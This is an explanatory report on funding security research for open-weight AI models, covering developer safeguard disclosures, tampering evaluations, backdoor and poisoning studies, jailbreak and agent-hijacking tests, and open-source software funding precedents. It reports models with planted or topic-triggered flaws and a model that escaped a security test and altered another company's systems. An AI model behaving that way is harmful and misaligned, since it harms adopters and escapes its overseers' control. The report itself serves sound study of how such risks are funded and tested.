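Government funding for research may replace private spending. In the example with one large firm, suppose a government gives $1 million to the same project. The firm wants total spending of $1.6 million, so it cuts its own contribution to $600,000 and the total doesn't change. A $5 million grant would displace all $1.6 million of the firm's money and raise total spending by only $3.4 million. In the example with 100 equal firms, a grant could displace at most $1,000 of private spending. A funder can reduce displacement by choosing work that companies wouldn't otherwise do, such as repeat tests of models that no vendor sells.

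The government may also choose projects badly. Suppose half its money goes to useless ones, so that each dollar of useful research costs $2. It should then spend $5 million to get $2.5 million of useful work, for a net gain of $5 million. That is far more than the $199,000 the equal firms gain alone, but less than the $6.4 million the group with one large firm gains without help, because the grant replaces the large firm's efficient spending with wasteful spending. If the government could pay only for work beyond the large firm's $1.6 million, it would spend $1.8 million to reach the same $2.5 million of useful work, and the net gain would rise to $6.6 million.

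Taxes have costs of their own. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that Samuelson's condition applies in its simple form only if taxes don't distort people's decisions, for example by discouraging work. If raising $1 costs society $1.30, the best amount in the example falls from $10 million to about $5.9 million. Economists disagree about how large this correction should be and whether to make it at all. Even with the correction, the best amount is well above what either group spends voluntarily.

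These objections matter most where a large company already does useful research. They are weaker where the benefits are spread thinly across many adopters or where most of the harm falls on people outside the market.

### Putting a number on the shortfall

The percentages in these examples illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for the real market. Casper and colleagues, like Banerjee and Aarne, argue that incentives are too weak, which suggests a shortfall but doesn't show how large it is. Estimating it in dollars would require knowing how much adopters and their customers stand to lose, how far additional research would reduce those losses, and how much organisations already spend.

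Suppose 1,000 adopters each have $20 million at stake, or $20 billion in total. A $10 million research programme breaks even if it reduces each adopter's chance of losing that money by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. An adopter paying for the programme alone would need a reduction of 50 percentage points to break even. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of such a loss, but a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is much more plausible than one of 50.

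The size of the shortfall depends just as much on existing spending. If total benefits follow the square-root curve 200√R and organisations already spend $1 million, another dollar brings about $3.16 of benefit. At $8 million it brings $1.12, so there is little left to gain. At $12 million it brings only 91 cents, so the market would be supplying too much.

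## Who does the research now, and what is left undone?

Developers, hosts, security companies, governments and universities all do some security research on open-weight models. If free riding is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to do work that brings them customers, governments to do work that serves their policies, and hardly anyone to do work that mainly helps strangers. Their published work mostly fits this prediction, although companies give away more than the example of 100 equal firms implies.

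### What developers report

A model's developer is best placed to test it, because the developer knows how it was made and can fix a flaw once, before anyone downloads a copy. Casper and colleagues examined what ten leading developers had reported about their safeguards. Using Hugging Face's figures for October 2025, they chose the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a large language model that year, and took the most downloaded model family from each. They then checked the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard.

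| Safeguard | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | 6 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace where a copy came from | 0 |

Most of the six companies said little about their training data. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences; OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph; and only IBM wrote a section. Some of these passages were about later safety training rather than the original data. DeepSeek and Z.ai were among the four companies that mentioned none of the five safeguards.

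Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote about its safeguards, not how good the work was. They offer three explanations for the gaps: developers may not use these techniques, they may use them without saying so, or the techniques may not work well enough yet. Even if Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 thoroughly, a hospital choosing between it and Alibaba's Qwen3 couldn't use the results unless Z.ai published them.

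Some evidence supports the third explanation. Researchers who design tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack these defences, the best last for only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but it still shows why a developer's own test isn't enough. The stronger defences also tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, so a developer could reasonably leave them out.

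Cost is a weaker excuse for not filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data to make its safeguards harder to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

A later report from the research institute RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), proposed evaluation methods that account for the particular risks of open weights. It also reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The two reviews used different criteria, so the drop from one in ten to one in 37 doesn't mean that practice got worse.

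Other assessments agree but add less evidence than their number suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls testing under malicious fine-tuning uncommon in practice, but cites both of these reviews as evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. It cites the models' Hugging Face pages, so it may also be counting safeguards as absent because they aren't mentioned. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both reviews and the paper on filtering, and commented on a risk framework that Z.ai helped to write. One person's involvement in so much of the evidence probably means that the field is short of specialists.

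### The one tampering evaluation

OpenAI was the exception among the ten developers, as it tested gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the modified models with other open and closed models.

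OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent and concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed each one. An outside review like this is stronger evidence than the developer's word alone, though OpenAI still chose which advice to follow.

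Even this evaluation was about misuse. A government can use it to judge whether criminals could make a weapon with gpt-oss, but a bank learns little from it about whether the model will write insecure code for the bank's programmers. The review by Casper and colleagues has a similar limit. None of its five categories of safeguards covers searching for backdoors, so a developer could report all five without ever having run a backdoor scan.

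Some developers publish tools that help adopters directly. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released separate models that check another model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. These filters are useful to adopters that want the protection, such as hospitals, even though criminals can leave them off. Casper and colleagues add that many open-weight developers take part in programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws.

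Safety testing varies widely between companies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models that year without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further tests of its models' capabilities. Özcan and colleagues conclude that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

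Z.ai has become more active since the 2025 review. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, covers every stage from identifying risks to governing them after release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers lose control of open-weight models after release. They acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for these models. The framework is evidence that at least one developer takes the subject seriously, but it isn't a test result.

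Developers of closed models contribute too. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but its researchers led the *Sleeper Agents* study and worked on the experiments with 250 poisoned documents. Anthropic trains its models on internet text, so it has its own reasons to understand poisoning. Adopters of open-weight models get the findings for free, although Anthropic may gain customers if those findings make open models look risky.

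### Hosts and security companies

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and posts public warnings about unsafe ones. Nguyen and Le used these warnings to identify almost 17,000 flagged models. Hugging Face also developed the safetensors format. Microsoft scans prominent models on Foundry for malware. Hosts have good reasons to do this work, because malware could damage their own systems as well as their customers', and an automated scan costs very little per file.

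Checking the weights for backdoors would be expensive. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Hugging Face hosts 151,448 models derived from Qwen alone. If an automated backdoor scan cost $100 per model, scanning all of them once would cost about $15 million. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce roughly 1,500 false alarms, which would cost another $3 million to investigate at the earlier figure of $2,000 each. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle even to find and remove models that break their content policies.

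Security companies usually test a few well-known models and publish the results. The tests of most interest to adopters check whether models write insecure code. In 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they had nothing to do with the programming task. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent.

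These are relative increases. If a model normally wrote a severe flaw in 20 per cent of its answers, "50 per cent more likely" would mean 30 per cent. "Up to" means that the effect was smaller for most topics.

The behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning, but the tests don't show that anyone planted it. A model trained to avoid certain subjects might write worse code as a side effect when a prompt involves them, though insecure code harms adopters whatever the cause. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants American developers to release more open-weight models, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

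The tests also show how useful published vendor research can be. The testers guessed which topics might matter, which is far easier than searching for an arbitrary string. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it had a reason to look for an alarming result, but any bank can now check the published finding by adding a few words to its own programming tasks.

Sometimes the advertising is more obvious. Cisco's *How safe are gpt oss safeguard models* reports tests of open models that OpenAI built for safety work. Cisco concludes that choosing a good model isn't enough to provide adequate security, then recommends its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The conclusion is reasonable, but Cisco had a commercial interest in finding that the models needed further protection.

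### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 35 organisations joined at the start, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SAP, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI, the only developer with a tampering evaluation in the 2025 review, wasn't invited, according to Straight Arrow. The Linux Foundation, which doesn't sell chips or models, took over management of the alliance in September.

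The early contributions are mostly software that surrounds a model:

- NVIDIA released research on building safer harnesses, the software that controls what an AI agent can do.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise offered tools that verify an AI system's identity before it can reach sensitive resources.
- IBM and Red Hat are helping to verify that nobody has tampered with software updates.
- Microsoft built a tool in which several AI agents search software for exploitable bugs.
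- Hugging Face shared a safer way to store models, apparently safetensors.
- SpaceXAI published the code of one of its AI programming tools.

Most of these would help a bank that runs agents, and the file format protects it from one kind of attack on the model itself. None would find a backdoor in the weights. Several also look like tools members had already built for their own use. That makes them easy to give away, but it also means the list reflects what members had available more than what adopters needed most.

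### Model Risk Bench

The alliance's work moved closer to testing models on 1 December 2026, when NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes it as a suite of tools that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other alliance members and published on GitHub. It combines a shared list of risks, tests for those risks, and further training to reduce them. Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI, Reflection, Inflection AI and Hirundo also contribute.

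The shared list, called the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, could help with the problem described earlier, that one company can't interpret another's claim that a model "passed". If two banks use the same definitions and tests, they can at least compare their results. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has already built the taxonomy into a safety index that ranks open and closed models. The index's tests include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

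A hospital can use the index to see which models refuse harmful requests without becoming useless. The suite may not be able to find a planted flaw, though. Infosecurity Magazine mentions benchmarking, further training and the detection of risks, but not a search for unknown triggers. The hospital also can't tell from a ranking of models whether the quantised copy it downloaded behaves like the version in the index.

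NVIDIA also leads the Nemotron Coalition, a separate group launched in March 2026. The security companies CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode contribute data and expertise to it so that American open models perform better on cybersecurity tasks. Better training data could lead to models that write safer code. But most of this work aims to improve capability and shouldn't count as testing a model for flaws.

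### Money and motives

The reports of these launches in The Indian Express, Infosecurity Magazine and Semafor describe tools, data, models and expertise, but give no sum of money for either the alliance or Model Risk Bench. These contributions can be valuable. An engineer who spends six months on a scanner costs a company as much as a cash grant for the same work would. But outsiders have a harder time telling how much members are contributing, or whether anyone will maintain the tools in two years.

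The alliance also has a political purpose. Semafor reports that it began while the White House was considering limits on Chinese open models, and the Treasury Secretary had said the week before that the administration would examine those models for stolen intellectual property. In its announcement, NVIDIA urged policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and argued that broad restrictions would leave defenders dependent on a few closed providers. NVIDIA and 24 other companies had recently signed an open letter asking the administration to reconsider its position on open-weight models.

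NVIDIA's commercial interest is just as clear, because it makes processors that companies need to run open-weight models. Suppose a $5 million testing tool persuades 100 hesitant companies to buy a $500,000 server each, and NVIDIA keeps 20 per cent of the price as profit. NVIDIA earns $10 million and can afford to give the tool away to everyone. It profits from the growth of the whole market for open-weight models, so it has a reason to pay for research that no single adopter would buy. NVIDIA is like the firm in the earlier examples that has much more to gain than the others.

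The same motive affects which research NVIDIA will want to fund. It earns back the $10 million by reassuring customers, and a tool that found a backdoor in a popular model might scare them away. NVIDIA also develops its own Nemotron models, helped write the taxonomy that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, and expects to buy Hugging Face, the main distribution site, for $12.93 billion. Publishing Model Risk Bench on GitHub gives outsiders some protection, since they can read the tests and run them on Nemotron. A prominent bad result for a member's own model would be a better sign of independence.

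### Tests by governments

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated several DeepSeek models alongside American ones. It tested whether common jailbreaks would get the models to comply with plainly malicious requests, whether attackers could hijack agents built on them, and how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

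According to the Manhattan Institute, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of the malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading narratives as the American models, even when CAISI ran the downloaded weights and asked its questions in English.

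The hijacking result matters most to an adopter, but the ratio doesn't show the underlying rates. If the ratio compares average success rates, the American rate can't have been more than about 8 per cent, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100 per cent. The rates could have been 1 and 12 per cent, or 8 and 96 per cent, and a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its payments would want to know which.

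OpenAI's gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, so open weights weren't the cause of the difference. The Manhattan Institute suggests that DeepSeek's vulnerability to jailbreaks may be a deliberate design and policy choice. DeepSeek may instead have spent less on safety training, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

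CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is a public good. A hospital can read the results for free, and the agency doesn't sell a competing product. But the US government competes with China over AI, which helps explain why CAISI chose to evaluate DeepSeek. The results don't cover the GLM models that Revolut runs or the Kimi model that Coinbase named.

The UK AI Security Institute does more research on methods. Its staff worked on the poisoning experiments with Anthropic, and *Deep Ignorance* lists the institute as an affiliation for at least six of its ten authors. Public money therefore paid for part of the work on filtering, and any developer can now copy the method. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that never learned a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it when someone supplies a textbook. They add that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to modify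 even a model that withstands thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning.

The institute also tracks how capable open models are. It found that the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025, the Manhattan Institute reports. These results are useful for judging misuse and suggest that adopters will soon have free models with very advanced hacking skills, but they don't show whether those models contain hidden flaws.

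### TrojAI

The US government has also funded research on backdoors directly. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds long-term research for US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to develop ways of detecting and removing hidden behaviour in AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested research teams' detectors on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen.

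Private companies have little reason to organise a shared test of backdoor detectors. Microsoft can test its own scanner on backdoors it planted, and a university can do the same with its own method, but their results are then hard to compare. The TrojAI programme funded a fair comparison as well as new detectors. It gave different teams the same models and prevented them from adjusting their detectors to the answers.

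Reese and colleagues reported some discouraging findings, such as the difficulty of removing a backdoor completely. Publishing failures helps other laboratories avoid spending money on methods that don't work, but a security company would have had trouble selling such results. TrojAI has now ended, but detectors that did well in the programme will need new tests on the larger models that developers continue to release.

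### The review that leaves out open models

The US government also has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of AI models before release. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the administration had disclosed little about the programme, but that the reviews apparently excluded open-weight models. This would leave out Chinese models and those released by American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI.

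MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, which was mainly a response to possible export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models. He agrees that banning open models would be a mistake, but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by sparing them from review too. If he is right, NVIDIA helped keep open-weight models out of tests that a government would have run or supervised, though it also helped create a free set of tests.

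MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. He sees no sense in testing the closed version rigorously and then exempting its successor because anyone can download it.

Testing an open model before release can be useful for adopters' safety, even though a criminal can remove the safeguards afterwards. A bank that downloads a model usually wants to keep the safeguards and may run exactly the file that the government tested, so the review would be more informative about the bank's risk than about a criminal's modified copy. MacCarthy answers the common objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless by arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training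 a copy on their outputs.

### Grants to universities and non-profits

Some grant amounts are public. In September 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave doctoral student Anudeep Das and two master's students $58,100 for research on backdoors in language models, according to the University of Waterloo's *Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy* (2025).

The students are studying backdoors that respond to text the model itself has generated. A tester who searches only for suspicious words in the user's input might miss these backdoors. The students also want to show that an attacker can set up a backdoor so that removing it damages the model's performance. This is research on attacks, so adopters will benefit mainly if it leads to better detectors or stops them from trusting weak ones.

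At the prices used earlier, $58,100 would pay for about half of one round of fuller testing, or 3 per cent of a large tampering evaluation. Spent entirely on computing, it would rent 16 H100 processors from Amazon for 25 days. Students cost less than consultants and can do useful experiments on small models, so a grant of this size can produce a good paper, but it can't support regular testing of trillion-parameter models.

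One grant doesn't show how much foundations spend on the field, and larger sums for AI safety can be misleading. RAND's *Canary* describes a project with METR that has a "major philanthropic commitment" from The Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at the conference organisation TED. The project evaluates the most advanced AI models before release, particularly for biological risks and autonomous behaviour. Some of its methods could help people who test open-weight models, and METR did review OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. But testing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen does little for a hospital that wants to know if its downloaded copy of a model contains a backdoor, so it would be wrong to count the whole project as money for this field.

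Non-profits also produce free tools. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by FAR.AI, measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size. Casper and colleagues welcome toolkits like this but say none yet covers the full range of ways to modify a model.

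### What nobody seems to pay for

The work that receives the least support is mostly repetitive. One example is running the existing backdoor scanners on each new release of GLM, Qwen and Kimi, then on the most popular quantised copies, and publishing every result. This would need money every month and would usually find nothing, so students and vendors have little reason to do it.

Tracing copies is a similar problem. If a researcher finds a backdoor in one model, adopters need to know which other models descend from it. Casper and colleagues report that charting the relationships between models on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, while thousands of new models may be uploaded every day. Those methods also can't handle models made by merging several parents. A developer could build an identifying mark into the weights, but common changes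 such as quantising or fine-tuning can make current marks undetectable.

A shared study could also make tampering evaluations much cheaper. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which attacks are necessary for a good test. The earlier example used 720 modified models at a cost of $1.95 million. If researchers showed that testing 36 well-chosen ones gave almost the same result, every later evaluator could spend about $98,000 instead. A single developer that funded the study would pay its full cost but get only a small part of the savings.

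The table groups the main kinds of research by how many parties support them. "None known" means that no organisation discussed here says it pays for the work, though some banks and cloud hosts may do it privately.

| Kind of research | Who funds it or does it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for jailbreaks, hijacking and insecure code | CAISI, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Booz Allen, NVIDIA and Microsoft with their partners | Several |
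| Malware scans, safer file formats and checks on software updates | Hugging Face, Microsoft, IBM and Red Hat | Several |
| How backdoors get in and how to detect them | Anthropic, Microsoft, UK AI Security Institute, IARPA, Open Philanthropy | Several |
| Tampering evaluations before release, and tools for them | OpenAI, with a review by METR, and FAR.AI | Few |
| Filtering training data to make safeguards harder to remove | UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI | Few |
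| Fair comparisons of different teams' backdoor detectors | IARPA, until TrojAI ended | Few |
| Reliable removal of backdoors | IARPA, until TrojAI ended | Few |
| Repeated backdoor scans of new versions and popular quantised copies | | None known |
| A continuous record of which models descend from which | | None known |
| A public list of tested files, with hashes and advice for non-specialists | | None known |

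## What happened when open-source software had the same funding problem?

Open-source software is the closest precedent for open-weight models. Companies and governments have spent more than a decade trying to fund the security of free programs that almost everyone uses, and most of the money has come after a disaster. That money has paid for finding and fixing many flaws, but the harm this has prevented is much harder to estimate.

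Most modern software consists largely of other people's code. When a bank's programmers need to encrypt a connection or log errors, they download a free library. That library may have begun as one person's hobby, and it can have millions of users but still only one or two maintainers, the people who review changes and release new versions. As in the example of 100 equal firms, no single company gains enough to pay a maintainer. In Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Matteo Collina, who helps steer the JavaScript system Node.js, describes the system's maintainers as overwhelmed by companies that "rely on it but contribute little".

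### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts the connection between a website and its visitors. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. To test the connection, one computer could send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't verify. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. Released versions had contained the flaw for two years.

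At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. The project earned most of its income from consulting, which paid for work that particular clients wanted and left little time to review the code everyone shared.

Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts large open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid for full-time work on OpenSSL and supported other neglected projects. Google and Microsoft could easily have afforded $100,000 a year before Heartbleed, but they probably lacked an obvious loss to prompt them and someone asking all the companies to pay at once.

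### Log4Shell and the Open Source Security Foundation

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, took over from the initiative in 2020. In October 2021 it announced $10 million in new commitments, so the industry already had a funded security body when the next disaster came that December.

Log4j is a logging library that volunteers maintained at the Apache Software Foundation. It treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch data from another computer. An attacker could exploit this flaw, known as Log4Shell, by typing such text into a login box. A server that logged the text might then download and run the attacker's program.

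The maintainers released a first fix within days, but Log4j was part of thousands of other programs, and many companies didn't know which of theirs contained it. A US government review in 2022 reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, and that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that department's time alone cost $3.3 million, almost as much as the Core Infrastructure Initiative's first pledges.

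In May 2022, after meetings at the White House, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published a plan to spend about $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged more than $30 million, about a fifth of that.

### The xz backdoor

Unlike Heartbleed and Log4Shell, the backdoor in xz Utils was deliberate. These file-compression tools had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work while other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

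With a salary, Collin might have depended less on a helpful stranger. But a fund that looked for productive contributors to xz might also have paid Jia Tan. Paying maintainers doesn't replace paying someone independent to check what they release. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, cites the attack (which it misdates to 2023) as a sign that attackers want access to the sites that distribute software.

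### Alpha-Omega

Google and Microsoft set up the Alpha-Omega fund in February 2022, two months after Log4Shell, with a joint grant of $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. Amazon Web Services later joined as a funder. Three of the four people leading the fund in 2024 worked for these companies, and the fourth, Michael Winser, had co-founded it while at Google. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) calls it a "directed fund" and says this arrangement helps it make decisions efficiently.

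The fund looks for widely used projects that could improve quickly with funding, and prefers organisations that can already hire and manage security staff. It doesn't rank projects by importance, because it sees no useful way to decide whether Node.js matters more than Python. In 2024 it made 20 grants to 15 organisations, worth $4,548,900 in total.

| Purpose | 2024 grants | Example of this kind of work |
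|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $2,860,000 | A full-time security developer for Python |
| Sites that distribute software | $662,400 | Signed records of origin for every package in the official index of Homebrew, a software installer |
| Audits and repairs | $626,500 | An audit that found critical flaws in the operating system FreeBSD |
| Experiments | $400,000 | Protection against malicious scripts in Jenkins, a tool for building software |

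OpenSSF reports nearly $6 million for the same year. The difference may come from an accounting change, since in 2024 Alpha-Omega began counting grants in the year the recipient uses the money instead of the year Alpha-Omega pays it.

Alpha-Omega set out to rid the 10,000 most important open-source projects of critical vulnerabilities, and it is unusually open about having missed that goal. It paid for scans of more than 9,000 projects, which led to just over 70 reports of vulnerabilities and other bugs. It also hoped to get projects to adopt better security practices, but many maintainers were already working nights and weekends and didn't want more to do. "Adding money isn't a quick fix," Alpha-Omega concluded. It also concluded that open-source projects are "remarkably secure", but that is hard to infer from a scan for the most common flaws, which could easily have missed the xz backdoor.

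A smaller experiment worked better. Alpha-Omega paid for work on the more than 700 projects that Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data processing, depends on. The work made the most progress when Airflow's maintainers personally contacted those projects' maintainers.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government began funding open-source infrastructure in October 2022 through the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. The federal economics ministry initially financed the fund, which had a budget of about €11.5 million in 2023. That was more than twice what Alpha-Omega granted in 2024, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon also support open-source security in other ways. By late 2024 the fund had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects.

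Developers apply by proposing specific work. The agency considers how widely people use the software, how much else depends on it, how vulnerable it is and whether the applicants can do the work. It then commissions the work under contract. It can fund security work as well as maintenance that companies find dull, such as updating build systems and writing tests. For example, it paid for development of Log4j after the Log4Shell vulnerability.

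The agency also supported FreeBSD with €686,400 in 2024, the same year Alpha-Omega paid $137,500 for audits of the project. This might be sensible cooperation, since Alpha-Omega paid mainly to find flaws and the agency to modernise the project's infrastructure. But funders that favour well-organised projects may also keep choosing the same ones and miss libraries whose only maintainer is too tired to apply. Alpha-Omega planned to fund three to five projects jointly with other organisations in 2025, and named the agency as a possible partner.

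The agency publishes how much it invests and what each project is supposed to do. Taxpayers can see where the money went, but completing the projects doesn't necessarily reduce the number of successful attacks.

### Money from AI companies in 2026

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, and someone has to check the resulting reports. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. By then Alpha-Omega had awarded more than $20 million, up from almost $8.6 million at the end of 2024.

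Several of these companies sell the models that people use to find the flaws. Maintainers, not the companies, have to handle the resulting reports, so part of the $12.5 million pays for work that the donors helped to create. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of Linux, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams.

Some of the largest announced sums are credits rather than cash. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Projects can use credits to search their code, but not to pay maintainers to check the results. Credits also cost Anthropic less than their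 face value if it prices its models above the cost of running them. The $4 million in donations may overlap with the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million, so adding the two could double-count some of the money.

Other efforts supply engineers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026) describes a coalition whose members pay fees and each lend one to ten engineers to coordinate reports of flaws and get the flaws fixed. The coalition received thousands of reports in its first two months, about 30 per cent of which were duplicates.

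Alpha-Omega now pays for 26 security engineers inside 11 open-source communities and organisations, according to its *SEIRs*. They started in May 2026 on six-month terms, which the fund has renewed once. One of them works on the programming language Rust, and the Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* says any extension of the post depends partly on the money available. Six months is a short time to learn a large project and earn its maintainers' trust.

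### What the money has achieved

The funders can show that they paid for useful work. A 2024 audit of RubyGems.org, which distributes libraries for the Ruby language, found 33 issues, one of high severity. The FreeBSD audit found flaws that could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take control of the computer running it, and the project's security team worked to repair them.

Counts of flaws, however, are poor evidence of reduced harm. Alpha-Omega reports that Drupal, a program for running websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. The funded engineers helped volunteers cope with a surge of discoveries made with AI. A rise in advisories could mean that Drupal is becoming safer, that more people are looking for flaws, or both. The fund's figure of about 7,300 findings checked or fixed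 in six months is even weaker evidence. It is a projection from the engineers' reports in two-week surveys, and Alpha-Omega says such figures are "not audited totals".

A better test would compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones on how many flaws attackers exploit, or on how soon users receive fixes. The comparison could still mislead, because Alpha-Omega prefers organisations that are ready to improve, and some would have improved without its money. Funders also choose important projects, which attract more attacks and might look worse than unfunded ones even if the grants worked well.

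Some outside researchers have tried to evaluate the effect of funding. *O$$ security* (Messieh, 2024), a proof-of-concept study published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, tests whether projects' funding correlates with their security practices. This is more useful than adding up grants, but a correlation can't show that the money caused the good practices, because well-run projects may find it easier to raise money. Good practices are also only a proxy for less harm.

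If another Log4Shell cost 100 large organisations $3.3 million each in staff time, the total would be $330 million, or 72 times the value of Alpha-Omega's 2024 grants. The grants are a reasonable bet because preventing even one such disaster could justify them, although nobody can identify a disaster they have prevented.

Funding has lasted longer than the news coverage of each crisis, but often under new names and for short terms. OpenSSF replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative after six years, and Alpha-Omega has continued beyond its first $5 million. But projects rarely become self-supporting. Alpha-Omega describes the path to self-funded security staff as "a long one", and aimed for only a third of the organisations it supports to have another source of security funding by the end of 2025.

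Free riding also continues. Public registries, where programmers download libraries, serve trillions of downloads a year, and many rely on donated computing credits and teams of two or three people, according to ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. Google, Microsoft, IBM and others signed a 2026 pledge calling for better funding, but it doesn't commit the registries to specific prices.

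### How far the comparison holds for models

The comparison works best for the software around a model. Companies run open-weight models with a program called vLLM, which is ordinary code. Alpha-Omega's *Blog* (2026) reports that Alpha-Omega paid for a security audit of vLLM that finished in October 2026. Existing funders can pay for more audits like this in the same way.

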